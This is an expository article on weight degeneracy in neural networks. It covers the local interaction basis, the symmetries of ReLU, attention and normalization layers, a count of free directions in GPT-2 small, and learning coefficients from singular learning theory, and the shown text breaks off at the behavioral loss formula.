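# Degenerate weights in neural networks and the local interaction basis

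## What it means to explain a network from its weights

A neural network is degenerate when many different settings of its weights give the same, or nearly the same, function or loss. Degeneracy makes it harder to work out how a network computes its answers from its internals, because a pattern in one weight setting may be absent from another that computes exactly the same function. In May 2024, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, published the local interaction basis (LIB), a method for rewriting a network's internal activations to remove some of this degeneracy.

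### Weights, activations and loss

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a chain of layers. In a typical layer, each number in the new list is a weighted sum of the numbers in the old one. The layer's weight matrix holds the weights, with a row for each output and a column for each input. Most layers then apply a fixed nonlinear function to each sum, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a nonlinear step, the whole chain would reduce to a single matrix multiplication. The numbers that pass between layers are the activations, and a neuron is one position in a layer's list. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input.

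Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, on average over a dataset. If we picture the loss as the height of a landscape with one horizontal axis for each weight, training moves downhill.

Two tables of derivatives describe how a network reacts to small changes. The Jacobian holds the first derivatives of later activations, or of the outputs, with respect to earlier activations. Each entry is the rate at which one later value changes with one earlier value. In a layer without a nonlinearity, the Jacobian is the weight matrix. With ReLUs, it varies from input to input because a neuron at zero passes nothing on. The Hessian holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, which describe the curvature of the loss. At a minimum of the loss, it determines how steeply the loss rises in each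 direction, and a direction of zero curvature is flat, at least to second order.

### What mechanistic interpretability tries to do

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out which algorithm a trained network runs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's reverse-engineering branch as taking the network apart into simpler pieces, forming a hypothesis about what each piece does, and testing the hypothesis. By the paper's standard, someone who understands a network's mechanisms should be able to use that knowledge to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. One of the paper's examples is a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that had learned modular addition, in which sums wrap around like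 the hours on a clock. Only after taking it apart did researchers recognize that it used a method based on Fourier transforms instead of adding and carrying as a person would.

Most work in the field studies activations. Sharkey and colleagues count this as a gap, because the mechanism consists of the weights and nonlinearities, and activations are only what it operates on. Explaining a network from its weights means dividing the weights into parts and stating what each part does to the activations that reach it. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that a network's weights amount to one long vector with no obvious divisions. The weight matrices are one way to divide that vector, but they come from the architecture, which need not match the computation the network learned. The paper's method looks for pieces that add up to the original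 weights, such that as few pieces as possible matter on any one input.

### Axes for activations

A basis is a set of directions used as axes. For example, a church's position on a map can be given as distances east and north of the station, or as distances along the river and away from it. The choice of axes changes the numbers but not the position. Similarly, the activations of a layer with 100 neurons are a point in a 100-dimensional space, and the neurons are one of infinitely many possible sets of axes for that space.

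Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses axes for a layer's activations by how much the activations vary along them. Over many inputs, the activations form a cloud of points. If the cloud is shaped like a flattened cigar, the first principal component points along its length, the second across its width, and the third through its thickness. If the cloud has no thickness in some direction, the layer never uses that direction on those inputs. PCA ignores later layers, so it can rank a direction first because the activations vary a lot along it, even if that direction has no effect on the output.

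Singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along the axes, and another rotation, where either rotation may include a reflection. In two dimensions, the matrix turns a disc into an ellipse. The singular values are the stretch factors along the ellipse's axes, and the singular vectors are the directions of those axes before and after the transformation. In these coordinates the matrix is diagonal, so each input direction feeds only one output direction. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) apply PCA to a layer's activations, then SVD to the Jacobians from that layer to the next.

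### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated features. One possible cause is superposition, in which a layer holds more features than it has dimensions (*Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022). A layer can do this if each feature is rarely present. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two features share one number, which one feature pushes to +1 and the other to −1. A ReLU readout is wrong only when both are present, which happens on one input in ten thousand if each appears independently on one input in a hundred. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that searches for such features by learning a long list of directions and rebuilding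 each activation vector from only a few of them.

Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues take two features that sit on two separate neurons and rotate them by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the feature directions are still at right angles, and rotating back recovers both features. The neurons were merely the wrong axes. The local interaction basis (LIB) researchers chose to test this possibility, in which the features form an ordinary basis with no more directions than dimensions, because it is simpler than superposition. According to Apollo Research's summary of the work, they also wanted to make a different bet from other researchers.

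### One function, many weights

The smallest network that shows the problem has one input, one hidden activation and one output:

y = a·b·x

Suppose a network's first layer multiplies the input x by a, and its second layer multiplies the result by b. The output is 6x whether (a, b) is (2, 3) or (6, 1). Someone who inspects the weights of the first network might report that a is small and that the second layer does most of the amplifying, but they would report the opposite for the second network. Since the two networks give the same output for every input, the fact that a is small in one of them doesn't explain what either computes.

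Other internal quantities also differ between the two networks, so using them instead of the weights does not help. For x = 1, the hidden activation is 2 in one network and 6 in the other. The derivative of the output with respect to a is b·x, so it is 3 in one and 1 in the other. The curvature of the loss differs too. Suppose the loss is the average of (abx − 6x)², and write m for the average of x². The Hessian then has one zero eigenvalue, for the direction that raises a while lowering b in proportion, and one eigenvalue of 2m(a² + b²), which is 26m for the first network and 74m for the second. The product ab is 6 in both networks.

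If a quantity changes under a transformation that exactly preserves a network's function, it is a property of the chosen parameters and not of the function (*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, 2026). People rely on such quantities, including gradient scores for ranking a network's parts. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) rescaled matched pairs of weight matrices in trained transformers and found that these scores changed while the predictions did not.

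The size of a would matter if training continued. A small gradient step would change the product ab by an amount proportional to a² + b², so the product would change nearly three times as much in the second network as in the first. The individual weights therefore affect how a network will learn, but only their product is needed to explain what it computes now.

Real layers have matrices in place of a and b, which gives more freedom to change the weights without changing the output. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives the two-layer linear network W₂W₁x as its first example. Replacing W₁ with gW₁ and W₂ with W₂g⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix g. For a hidden layer of width 100, g has 10,000 entries. Because g can be a rotation, it can change the directions of the hidden activations as well as their sizes, so a sentence like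 "neuron 7 detects French" can be true of one network and false of another that computes the same function. A ReLU between the layers rules out most of these changes, but parts of language models still have all the freedom of the linear case. In an attention head, the transformer component that moves information between words, the matrices W_V and W_O affect the output only through their product, as Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) note in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

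### Freedom on every input and freedom on the data

Changing a and b so that they offset each other leaves the network's output the same for every x. Such a change is a reparameterization symmetry, which follows from the form of the network alone.

Another kind of freedom depends on the inputs. Suppose y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of two pixels that happen to match in every image of the dataset. Then only the sum w₁ + w₂ affects the output on the dataset, so the weights (5, 1) and (3, 3) give the same results. Raising w₁ while lowering w₂ by the same amount is a free direction, meaning a direction in weight space along which the function on the dataset does not change. The two networks can still differ on other images. If the first pixel has brightness 1 and the second 0, they output 5 and 3.

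Whether an explanation may discard this second kind of freedom depends on its purpose. The split between w₁ and w₂ is as arbitrary as the split between a and b if the aim is to describe how the network handles its data, but it matters if the aim is to predict behavior on arbitrary inputs, which is part of the standard that Sharkey and colleagues set. Bushnaq and colleagues give a partial answer based on weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights that is commonly used in training. Of all the pairs that add up to 6, (3, 3) has the smallest sum of squares, and it ignores any difference between the two pixels. Weight decay thus pushes a network toward weights that ignore variation that was absent from the training data, though it doesn't guarantee them. Unlike the pixels in this example, real activations always vary at least slightly in every direction, so someone has to decide how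 little variation counts as none.

### The proposal

Bushnaq and colleagues propose that a description of a network unaffected by this freedom is likely to be easier to interpret. They reason that weights with no part in the computation still sit in the matrices and hide the structure that matters, so removing them should make that structure easier to see. They expect interactions to become sparser, meaning that more pairs of directions in neighboring layers have no effect on each other. In the example of y = a·b·x, the description they want is the single number 6 instead of the two weights. For a whole network, they would like a description with as many numbers as the network has effective parameters, a count they adapt from singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that deals with degenerate models of this kind. According to Apollo Research's summary, they start from the loss because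 training lowers it, so the loss landscape must determine which features a network learns.

Invariance to reparameterization is not enough to make a description useful, since a complete table of inputs and outputs is also invariant but reveals nothing about the mechanism. Another criterion is needed to choose among the invariant descriptions, and LIB uses the sparsity of the interactions. For the special case of fully connected ReLU networks, Bushnaq and colleagues prove that each degree of freedom from certain sources allows a choice of axes with at least one more pair of directions that do not interact. They conjecture that this leads to a network a person can understand. The conjecture also assumes that a basis with no more directions than dimensions is good enough, which superposition would undermine. LIB's first trials went well on two small networks and poorly on language models.

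Researchers can determine mathematically which weight changes leave a network's output the same and how many effective parameters remain. In experiments, they can change the weights without changing the function to see which interpretability results survive. They can also compare LIB with PCA on small networks and language models to see whether interactions become sparser or features clearer. By measuring trained networks, they can find out how much degeneracy there is to remove and whether directions that hardly affect the loss are safe to ignore.

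## Theory: weight changes that never alter the output

In y = a·b·x, multiplying a by a nonzero constant and dividing b by the same constant leaves y unchanged. Nearly every part of a modern network allows similar changes, and Zhao and colleagues give a rule that covers most of them. Suppose two layers compute W₂σ(W₁x), where σ is the nonlinearity. If applying a matrix g before σ has the same effect as applying some matrix ρ(g) after it, then replacing W₁ with gW₁ and W₂ with W₂ρ(g)⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged on every input. In a linear network any invertible g works, but each nonlinearity restricts g differently.

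### Neurons

Most nonlinearities act on every neuron in the same way, so g can be a permutation, which reorders the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂ together. A layer of h neurons has h! such orderings. Each ordering keeps a neuron's incoming weights paired with its outgoing weights, so the neuron's position in the layer doesn't affect the output.

With ReLU, g can also multiply a neuron's input by any positive number α, because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z). Hashimoto, Hirono and Sannai (2024), in *Unification of Symmetries Inside Neural Networks*, write out this change with the bias b, the constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum:

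w_in → α·w_in,  b → α·b,  w_out → w_out / α

The directions of the two weight vectors and the product of their lengths stay the same, but each individual length can take any positive value. Hashimoto and colleagues call this a gauge symmetry, after the redundant descriptions that physicists use for fields. Each α affects only the weights attached to one neuron, much as a gauge transformation in physics can vary across space and time.

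Other nonlinearities allow fewer of these changes than ReLU. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of a tanh neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together leaves the output unchanged, but rescaling them does not. GPT-2, the language model in the worked example below, uses GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU without its scaling property, so permuting neurons is the only one of these changes that preserves its output.

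Many newer language models use SwiGLU blocks, which compute each hidden value as the product of a gate and an "up" value. *GaugeQuant* (2026) writes the block as [σ(XW_gate) ⊙ (XW_up)]W_down, where the rows of X are tokens (word pieces) and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Only the gate passes through the nonlinearity σ, so multiplying one hidden unit's up weights by any nonzero c and dividing its down weights by c leaves the output unchanged. The gate weights can't be rescaled this way, because their size affects how sharply the unit switches on.

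### Attention heads

For each token vector x_i, an attention head computes a query W_Q x_i, a key W_K x_i and a value W_V x_i. The score between tokens i and j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, which equals x_iᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)x_j. The softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then averages the values with these weights and multiplies the result by W_O.

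Just as the value and output matrices affect the output only through W_O W_V, the query and key matrices affect it only through W_QᵀW_K. (Papers that write tokens as rows call these products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O.) For any invertible matrices A and B, the following changes leave the head's function as it was, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A:

W_Q → A·W_Q,  W_K → A⁻ᵀ·W_K

W_V → B·W_V,  W_O → W_O·B⁻¹

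Suppose a head of width 2 produces the query (1, 0) and the key (3, 1), which gives a score of 3. Let A be the matrix that adds the first coordinate to the second. The query becomes (1, 1), the key becomes (2, 1), and the score is still 3, although the query now uses both of the head's internal axes instead of one. Such a change can alter a single row of W_Q, the length of a query, or the angle between two queries, but it preserves the product W_QᵀW_K, which determines which directions in the token vectors the head compares and how strongly.

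François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, apply the same matrix to both members of the query-key pair, so they allow only rotations. Applying A to one member and A⁻ᵀ to the other leaves the output unchanged for any invertible A. The value-output pair also allows any invertible matrix.

Reordering the attention heads in a layer also leaves its output unchanged, because the layer sums the heads' outputs. A layer with 12 heads has 12!, or about 479 million, equivalent orderings.

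### Rotary positions, shared keys and biases

Several common design choices change how much freedom a head has, including how the model represents word order. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token vector before the first layer. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that fixed sinusoidal position vectors leave the symmetries of attention intact, because they only shift its input. The same reasoning applies to GPT-2's learned vectors.

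Rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Llama and Qwen models use, rotates the queries and keys instead. It pairs up the head's axes and turns each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The score then contains W_QᵀRW_K, where the rotation R depends on the distance between the two tokens. Since R stands between the two matrices, A cancels only if its transpose commutes with R at every distance. Matrices that satisfy this rotate and scale each pair of axes separately, which Tran and colleagues describe as one nonzero complex number per pair. For a head of width 64, the query-key freedom falls from 64² = 4,096 dimensions to 64. RoPE does not rotate the values, so the value-output pair keeps all 4,096.

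RoPE thus gives a head's query and key axes some meaning. Pairs that rotate at different rates cannot mix, but the orientation within each pair remains arbitrary. The scores now depend on W_QᵀRW_K at every distance, so W_QᵀW_K alone no longer determines them.

Grouped-query attention saves memory by having several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, points out that this sharing ties together the symmetries of the heads in a group. When A changes the shared keys, every query matrix in the group needs the matching change. A layer with 32 heads in 8 groups therefore has 8 independent choices of A and 8 of B, compared with 32 of each in ordinary attention.

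The query and key biases have to change along with their matrices, to A·b_Q and A⁻ᵀ·b_K. Biases also allow a few more weight changes that leave the output the same. Morrow also shows that the key bias has no effect. It adds the same amount to every score of a given query, and softmax depends only on the differences between scores. With RoPE, the key bias does matter, because the rotation turns it by a different angle at each position. The value bias adds the same vector to the output at every token, because the attention weights sum to 1, so the output bias can replace it.

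### Normalization and the residual stream

Each block of a transformer reads from and adds to the residual stream, a running vector for each token. In GPT-2 small, this vector has 768 entries. Before a block reads the vector, layer normalization (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β.

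Rescaling a normalization layer's learned scale γ and shift β doesn't change the output if the next weight matrix W is rescaled to compensate. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) gives the change as γ → γD, β → βD and W → D⁻¹W, where D is a diagonal matrix and tokens are rows. Before an attention layer, W stands for the query, key and value matrices of all the heads together. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (Shirodkar, 2026) compares this with ReLU scaling, where the product of the paired norms affects the network but their ratio can change without affecting the output. The shift β is also redundant if the next layer has biases, since they can include its effect.

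LayerNorm's mean subtraction creates another exact symmetry. If a block adds the same number to all 768 entries of the stream, the next LayerNorm removes it. Adding the same row of numbers to every row of W_O therefore leaves the output unchanged. RMSNorm, a simpler variant that doesn't subtract the mean, lacks this symmetry. Dividing by the standard deviation gives only a near symmetry. If every layer wrote twice as much into the stream, the normalized vectors would change very slightly, because implementations add a tiny constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero.

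Changing the axes of the residual stream is harder. Van Nierop (2024) explains in *Transformer models are gauge invariant* that each block adds its output to what is already there, so any change of axes must be the same for every block. LayerNorm further restricts the change to rotations, which preserve a vector's length, and only those that leave the all-ones direction in place. Van Nierop counts these rotations as exact symmetries.

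This count is too high for GPT-2. The learned scales apply to the original axes, and in most places the next weight matrix can correct the mismatch after a rotation. But GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vectors into predictions. The scales of the last LayerNorm apply between these two uses, and the matrix cannot be adjusted differently for each. Reordering the entries of the stream is always a symmetry, provided γ and β are reordered too. Wolanowsky and colleagues include this permutation, shared by all blocks, in their symmetry group.

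Training can also favor the original axes. The optimizer Adam scales each weight's update by that weight's gradient history. Shirodkar notes that this rule respects a symmetry only if it just permutes the weights, so equivalent networks in rotated coordinates would train differently. The residual stream therefore has a partly preferred basis, but the function a network computes does not depend on the basis chosen for a head's value axes.

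### Choosing one version of the weights

Fixing the gauge means using a rule to pick one weight setting from each family of equivalent ones. For y = a·b·x where ab = 6, the rule "a equals b and both are positive" picks √6 for each. For a ReLU neuron, a similar rule makes the incoming and outgoing weight vectors equally long.

Morrow gives a rule for the query-key pair that uses the singular value decomposition (SVD). Suppose that the product W_QᵀW_K has the SVD UΣVᵀ, with only the nonzero singular values kept. Then one can set

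W_Q = Σ^½Uᵀ,  W_K = Σ^½Vᵀ

The head's internal axes are now the singular directions of the product, and each matrix in the pair is scaled along each axis by the square root of that axis's singular value. If the singular values all differ, the only remaining choices are the order of the axes and their signs. In a GPT-2 small head, W_Q and W_K have 2 × 64 × 768 = 98,304 entries, but this form has only 94,208 independent numbers. The difference is 4,096, the dimension of the group of invertible 64 × 64 matrices.

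Morrow considers this impractical during training, because each update would require two SVDs per attention layer. For a finished network, one pass is enough. The rule does not work for RoPE, since the SVD would mix pairs of axes that rotate at different rates.

Weight decay fixes part of the gauge during training. Of all the pairs with the product 6, the one with a = b has the smallest sum of squares. Similarly, for a given matrix product W_O W_V, the sum of squares is smallest when W_OᵀW_O = W_V W_Vᵀ. The SVD form satisfies this condition, and so does every rotated version of it, because rotating a head's axes does not change the sum of squares. Of the 4,096 dimensions, weight decay fixes 2,080 and leaves the 2,016 rotations free. The value axes inside a head would therefore still be arbitrary even if training with weight decay reached the exact minimum.

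The singular directions are a convention as well. They are always at right angles to each other, but the features in a head need not be. If two singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can also rotate the corresponding directions a long way. François and Ravera prefer computing with the invariant products directly to choosing axes, but they have not tested this on trained models.

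### The count for GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so 144 heads, each of width 64. Each head has one free invertible 64 × 64 matrix for its query-key pair and another for its value-output pair. This gives

2 × 64² × 144 = 1,179,648

free directions. They are all independent if the weight matrices of the heads have full rank. The model has about 124 million parameters, so the free directions make up 0.95% of the total.

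These directions are tangent to a curved surface. As Morrow notes, a straight step along one of them preserves the product only to first order. In the small example, moving from (a, b) to (a + εa, b − εb) changes the product from ab to ab(1 − ε²). The weights have to follow the curve to keep the function exactly the same.

The smaller continuous symmetries barely change the total:

| Source of freedom | Calculation | Free directions |
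|---|---|---|
| Query-key pairs | 144 × 64² | 589,824 |
| Value-output pairs | 144 × 64² | 589,824 |
| Key and value biases | 12 × 2 × 768 | 18,432 |
| LayerNorm scales | 24 × 768 | 18,432 |
| LayerNorm shifts | 24 × 768 | 18,432 |
| Equal additions to all stream entries | 12 × (768 + 3,072) | 46,080 |
| Total | | 1,281,024 |

The LayerNorm rows exclude the final normalization because the shared token matrix cannot freely compensate for changes to its scales and shifts. The last row counts the columns of the two matrices in each block that write to the residual stream, one in the attention layer and one in the feed-forward layer. The list omits permutations of neurons and heads because they produce separate copies of a network, not directions in which the weights can change continuously. The total is 1.03% of the parameters.

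Van Nierop counts 1,473,409 free directions in GPT-2 small because he adds 293,761 rotations of the residual stream. The total is 1.3% of the 117 million parameters he assumes. His formula gives 0.7% for GPT-2 XL and 0.3%, or 201 million directions, for a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model. This LLaMA figure leaves out the effect of RoPE. The smaller query-key group that RoPE allows reduces it to about 118 million directions, or 0.2%.

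The share of free weights is small because attention heads are narrow. Morrow calculates that in a layer with H heads, whose widths add up to the width of the residual stream, a fraction 1/(2H) of the attention weights is free. That is one twenty-fourth for 12 heads, compared with half for a single head as wide as the stream. Attention accounts for only part of the model's weights, so the free weights are an even smaller share of the total.

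Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, find a similar number, more than 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a transformer with 110 million parameters. They also applied symmetry transformations to pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The outputs stayed the same to machine precision, while transformations outside the symmetry group caused large errors.

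Removing every symmetry in the table would leave about 99% of GPT-2 small's parameters. If a language model has far fewer effective parameters than weights, these symmetries account for almost none of the difference. The rest would have to come from weight changes that preserve the output only at the particular weights training found, or only on the data.

### Whether the list is complete

The count would be too low if the architecture had undiscovered symmetries. A function's fiber is the set of all weight settings that compute it. A list of symmetries is complete if those symmetries can turn any point in a fiber into any other. Most theorems prove completeness for generic weights, meaning all weights except a set of zero volume.

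The oldest results concern tanh networks. According to Zhao and colleagues, Sussmann (1992) and Fefferman and Markel (1993) proved that, under certain conditions, two fully connected tanh networks that compute the same function differ only by permutations and sign flips of their neurons.

In ReLU networks, some weight changes preserve the output even though no scaling or permutation can produce them. Researchers call these hidden symmetries. For example, a neuron ReLU(ax + b) with a = 0 outputs zero for both b = 0 and b = −1. Two-layer ReLU networks have no hidden symmetries unless two neurons switch on and off along the same boundary. For deeper networks, Zhao and colleagues survey theorems that guarantee only that a set of weights with positive volume has no hidden symmetries, provided that the layers never widen or that all of them are wider than the input. In experiments by Grigsby and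 colleagues, hidden symmetries were less common in wider networks and more common in deeper ones.

For a single attention layer, the list is essentially complete. Tran and colleagues restate a 2025 theorem about attention without RoPE. Suppose two layers compute the same function, all their weight matrices have full rank, and no two heads in a layer share the same product W_QᵀW_K. Then the layers have the same number of heads, and reordering the heads and changing their internal axes turns one layer into the other. Tran and colleagues extend the result to RoPE, where the group of such changes is smaller. Wang and Wang prove completeness for both cases under similar conditions. The attention groups in these theorems do not include the bias shifts, which are additional changes in models with biases.

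*Generic Fibers and Functional Dimension of Multi-Head Attention* (Henry, 2026) also proves that generic attention layers have no hidden symmetries and derives their functional dimension, the number of independent directions in which a small weight change alters the function. For one attention layer of GPT-2 small, without biases, the matrices have 2,359,296 entries and 98,304 independent directions that leave the output unchanged, so the functional dimension is 2,260,992. When Henry varied the number of heads while keeping the number of parameters fixed, the amount that the models could memorize per parameter changed. Differences in functional dimension explained most of that variation.

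The exceptions that generic theorems set aside can matter for trained networks. If several heads have the same product W_QᵀW_K, they attend to the same tokens with the same weights, and only the sum of their W_O W_V products affects the output. Ông and Bökman (2026), in *Inherent Trade-Offs When Enforcing Correct Data Symmetries in Multi-Head Self-Attention*, saw heads cluster this way when they trained a 32-head layer on addition modulo 15, with an extra loss term that pushed the layer to respect the task's symmetry. Three heads converged on one query-key product, and another 18 formed nine matching pairs. Without the extra term, the layer learned the task but did not respect its symmetry, so the experiment does not show how often clusters form in ordinary training.

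Less is known about several layers in a row. *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (Henry, Marchetti and Kohn, 2024) describes the generic fibers for any number of attention layers without softmax normalization. Henry and colleagues prove a similar result for one layer of normalized attention. They conjecture that it also holds for deeper networks and check this numerically. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) covers stacks of softmax attention layers, but it omits feed-forward layers and LayerNorm to keep the mathematics tractable.

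For whole language models, Wang and Wang give the symmetry group as a product of one group per layer. This product leaves out changes that involve all layers at once, such as reordering the entries of the residual stream along with the token embeddings. Wolanowsky and colleagues include that reordering but state that their group is not the largest possible, since it lacks the LayerNorm rescaling. It therefore remains unproved that any known group contains every symmetry of a whole transformer with its feed-forward layers, normalization and shared token matrix.

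## Theory: how singular learning theory counts effective parameters

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures how freely the weights can vary by the volume of weight space in which the loss is close to its minimum, so it does not need a complete list of symmetries.

### Volume as a way of counting

Let V(ε) be the volume of the region where the loss exceeds its minimum by less than ε. Lowering ε shrinks the region, and it shrinks faster when more weights matter. In an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with d weights, the region's width is proportional to √ε in each direction, so V(ε) is proportional to ε^(d/2). A weight with no effect on the loss keeps its full range however small ε gets, so it adds nothing to the exponent. For general smooth losses, as ε goes to zero,

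V(ε) ≈ C · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. The multiplicity m is a positive whole number that adds only a slowly varying logarithmic factor, and C is a constant. One can measure the slope of log V against log ε at a finite ε. This slope, λ(ε), approaches λ as ε goes to 0.

A network has many minima, some more degenerate than others, so Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, restrict the volume to a small ball around one minimum. They call the resulting exponent λ the local learning coefficient (LLC). They interpret it as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when an already small error is halved, provided the multiplicity is 1. They also prove that smooth, invertible changes of coordinates do not affect it. The two versions of y = a·b·x with ab = 6 had different Hessians, but both have an LLC of 1/2. Twice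 that is 1, which matches the single number ab that determines the function.

### Four small landscapes

Take three weights, each between −1 and 1, and the loss L = w₁². The loss is below ε when w₁ lies within √ε of zero, whatever the other two weights are. The volume is 2√ε × 2 × 2 = 8√ε, so λ = 1/2 and 2λ = 1. If all three weights contributed a squared term, the region would be a ball of radius √ε, and λ would be 3/2. In cases like these, where every direction is either quadratic or completely free, λ is half the rank of the Hessian.

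The loss L = w₁²w₂² breaks that rule. It is zero whenever either weight is zero, so its minima form a cross made of the two axes. At the origin every second derivative is zero, and a count based on the Hessian would give no effective parameters. But moving off both axes at once does raise the loss. With both weights between −1 and 1, the region below ε has the area

V(ε) = 4√ε · (1 + ½ log 1/ε)

so λ = 1/2 with multiplicity 2. Elsewhere on the cross λ is also 1/2, but the multiplicity is 1. The logarithm makes the limit slow to arrive: the slope is only 0.41 at ε = 10⁻⁴.

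The quartic loss L = w⁴ also has no curvature at its minimum. The loss is below ε when |w| < ε^¼, so V = 2ε^¼ and λ = 1/4. This weight counts as half a parameter, because the loss constrains it, but more loosely than a quadratic loss would. When the loss is a sum of terms that depend on separate groups of weights, the λ values of the terms add, so w₁² + w₂⁴ has λ = 3/4.

Bushnaq and colleagues use L = c²w² + w⁴, with a small c, to show that the count can depend on ε. The two terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴. For ε far below c⁴, the quadratic term dominates and V ≈ 2√ε/c, which gives an exponent of 1/2. Far above c⁴, the quartic term dominates, so V ≈ 2ε^¼ and the exponent is 1/4. (The paper prints the boundary as c^¼, a misprint.) Solving for the edge of the region gives the exact slope, (c² + w²)/(2c² + 4w²), where w is the positive weight at which the loss equals ε. For c = 0.1,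 the boundary is at 10⁻⁴:

| ε | λ(ε) | 2λ(ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.495 | 0.99 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.362 | 0.72 |
| 10⁻² | 0.262 | 0.52 |

### The role of λ in Bayesian learning

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over weight settings, and updates it to a posterior by raising or lowering the probability of each setting according to how well it predicts the data. Statisticians prefer models with lower free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the average probability that the model gives to the data, where the average is taken over the prior. For ordinary models with d parameters and n data points, the free energy is approximately n times the best loss plus (d/2)·log n. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for comparing models, uses this formula.

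The penalty can also be derived from a volume. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety* that the posterior of an ordinary model concentrates in a ball whose radius shrinks like 1/√n. The ball's volume shrinks like n^(−d/2), and the negative logarithm of that is (d/2)·log n. Watanabe proved that λ·log n replaces this term in degenerate models, so 2λ replaces the parameter count d. His theorem assumes that the loss is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. If the model can also represent the true distribution exactly, the posterior's average prediction has an expected error of about λ/n on new data.

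The formula also applies to competing solutions within one network. Suppose two regions have equal loss and coefficients of 10 and 12. After n = 10⁶ data points, the more degenerate region has about n² = 10¹² times the posterior probability of the other, ignoring constants and logarithms. But the loss term grows faster with n than the penalty does, so the two regions would be equally probable if the less degenerate one had a loss only 0.000028 lower per data point.

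### Exact coefficients for small networks

Mathematicians have worked out λ exactly for only a few kinds of network. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, give a formula for two-layer networks that square each hidden neuron's input. With d inputs, p outputs and K hidden neurons,

λ = K(d + p − 1)/2

as long as K(d + p − 1) is below the number of independent coefficients the outputs can have. Each neuron has d + p weights and loses one because scaling its incoming weights by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α² changes nothing. At typical weights, then, the effective parameters are simply the weights minus the symmetries. A trained network can be more degenerate than that. If only some of its neurons do distinct work, the formula applies with that smaller number in place of K, provided the solution is otherwise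 typical.

Surplus neurons can add far fewer effective parameters than they have weights. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives an upper bound on their contribution to 2λ by counting terms in the activation function's power series, starting with the lowest order. Each term counts as one parameter and uses up as many of the surplus neurons' incoming weights as its order. If too few incoming weights remain for a whole term, the matching fraction of it is counted. The number of outgoing weights limits how many terms can be counted. For tanh, the orders are 1, 3, 5 and so on. In a network with one input and one output, a single surplus neuron has one incoming weight, which covers the first term, so its two weights count as one parameter. Near zero, its contribution to the loss behaves like w₁²w₂². Two surplus neurons have two incoming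 weights, which cover the first term and a third of the second, so their four weights count as 4/3 of a parameter.

Kurumadani's bound equals the coefficient known from earlier work when there is one input, but the true value can be lower when there are two or more. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that computes the coefficient λ exactly for models with two weights and a polynomial loss. Applying the algorithm to networks that reuse the same weights in every layer shows that adding layers can reduce λ.

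### From the loss to the function

Bushnaq and colleagues want to count the weight changes that leave a network's function nearly the same, and they find the standard LLC unsuited to this. It depends on the average loss, so two networks that make different mistakes can count as the same solution if their average losses are equal. It also requires a local minimum, but researchers often study networks that have not finished training. Relatedly, Levine notes that at a saddle, where the loss falls in some directions, the volume of weights with loss below a given level does not shrink to zero as that level approaches the loss at the saddle.

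Their answer to both problems is the behavioral loss, which compares a changed network with weights θ to the trained one with weights θ*:

L_B(θ) = (1/n) Σₓ ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖²

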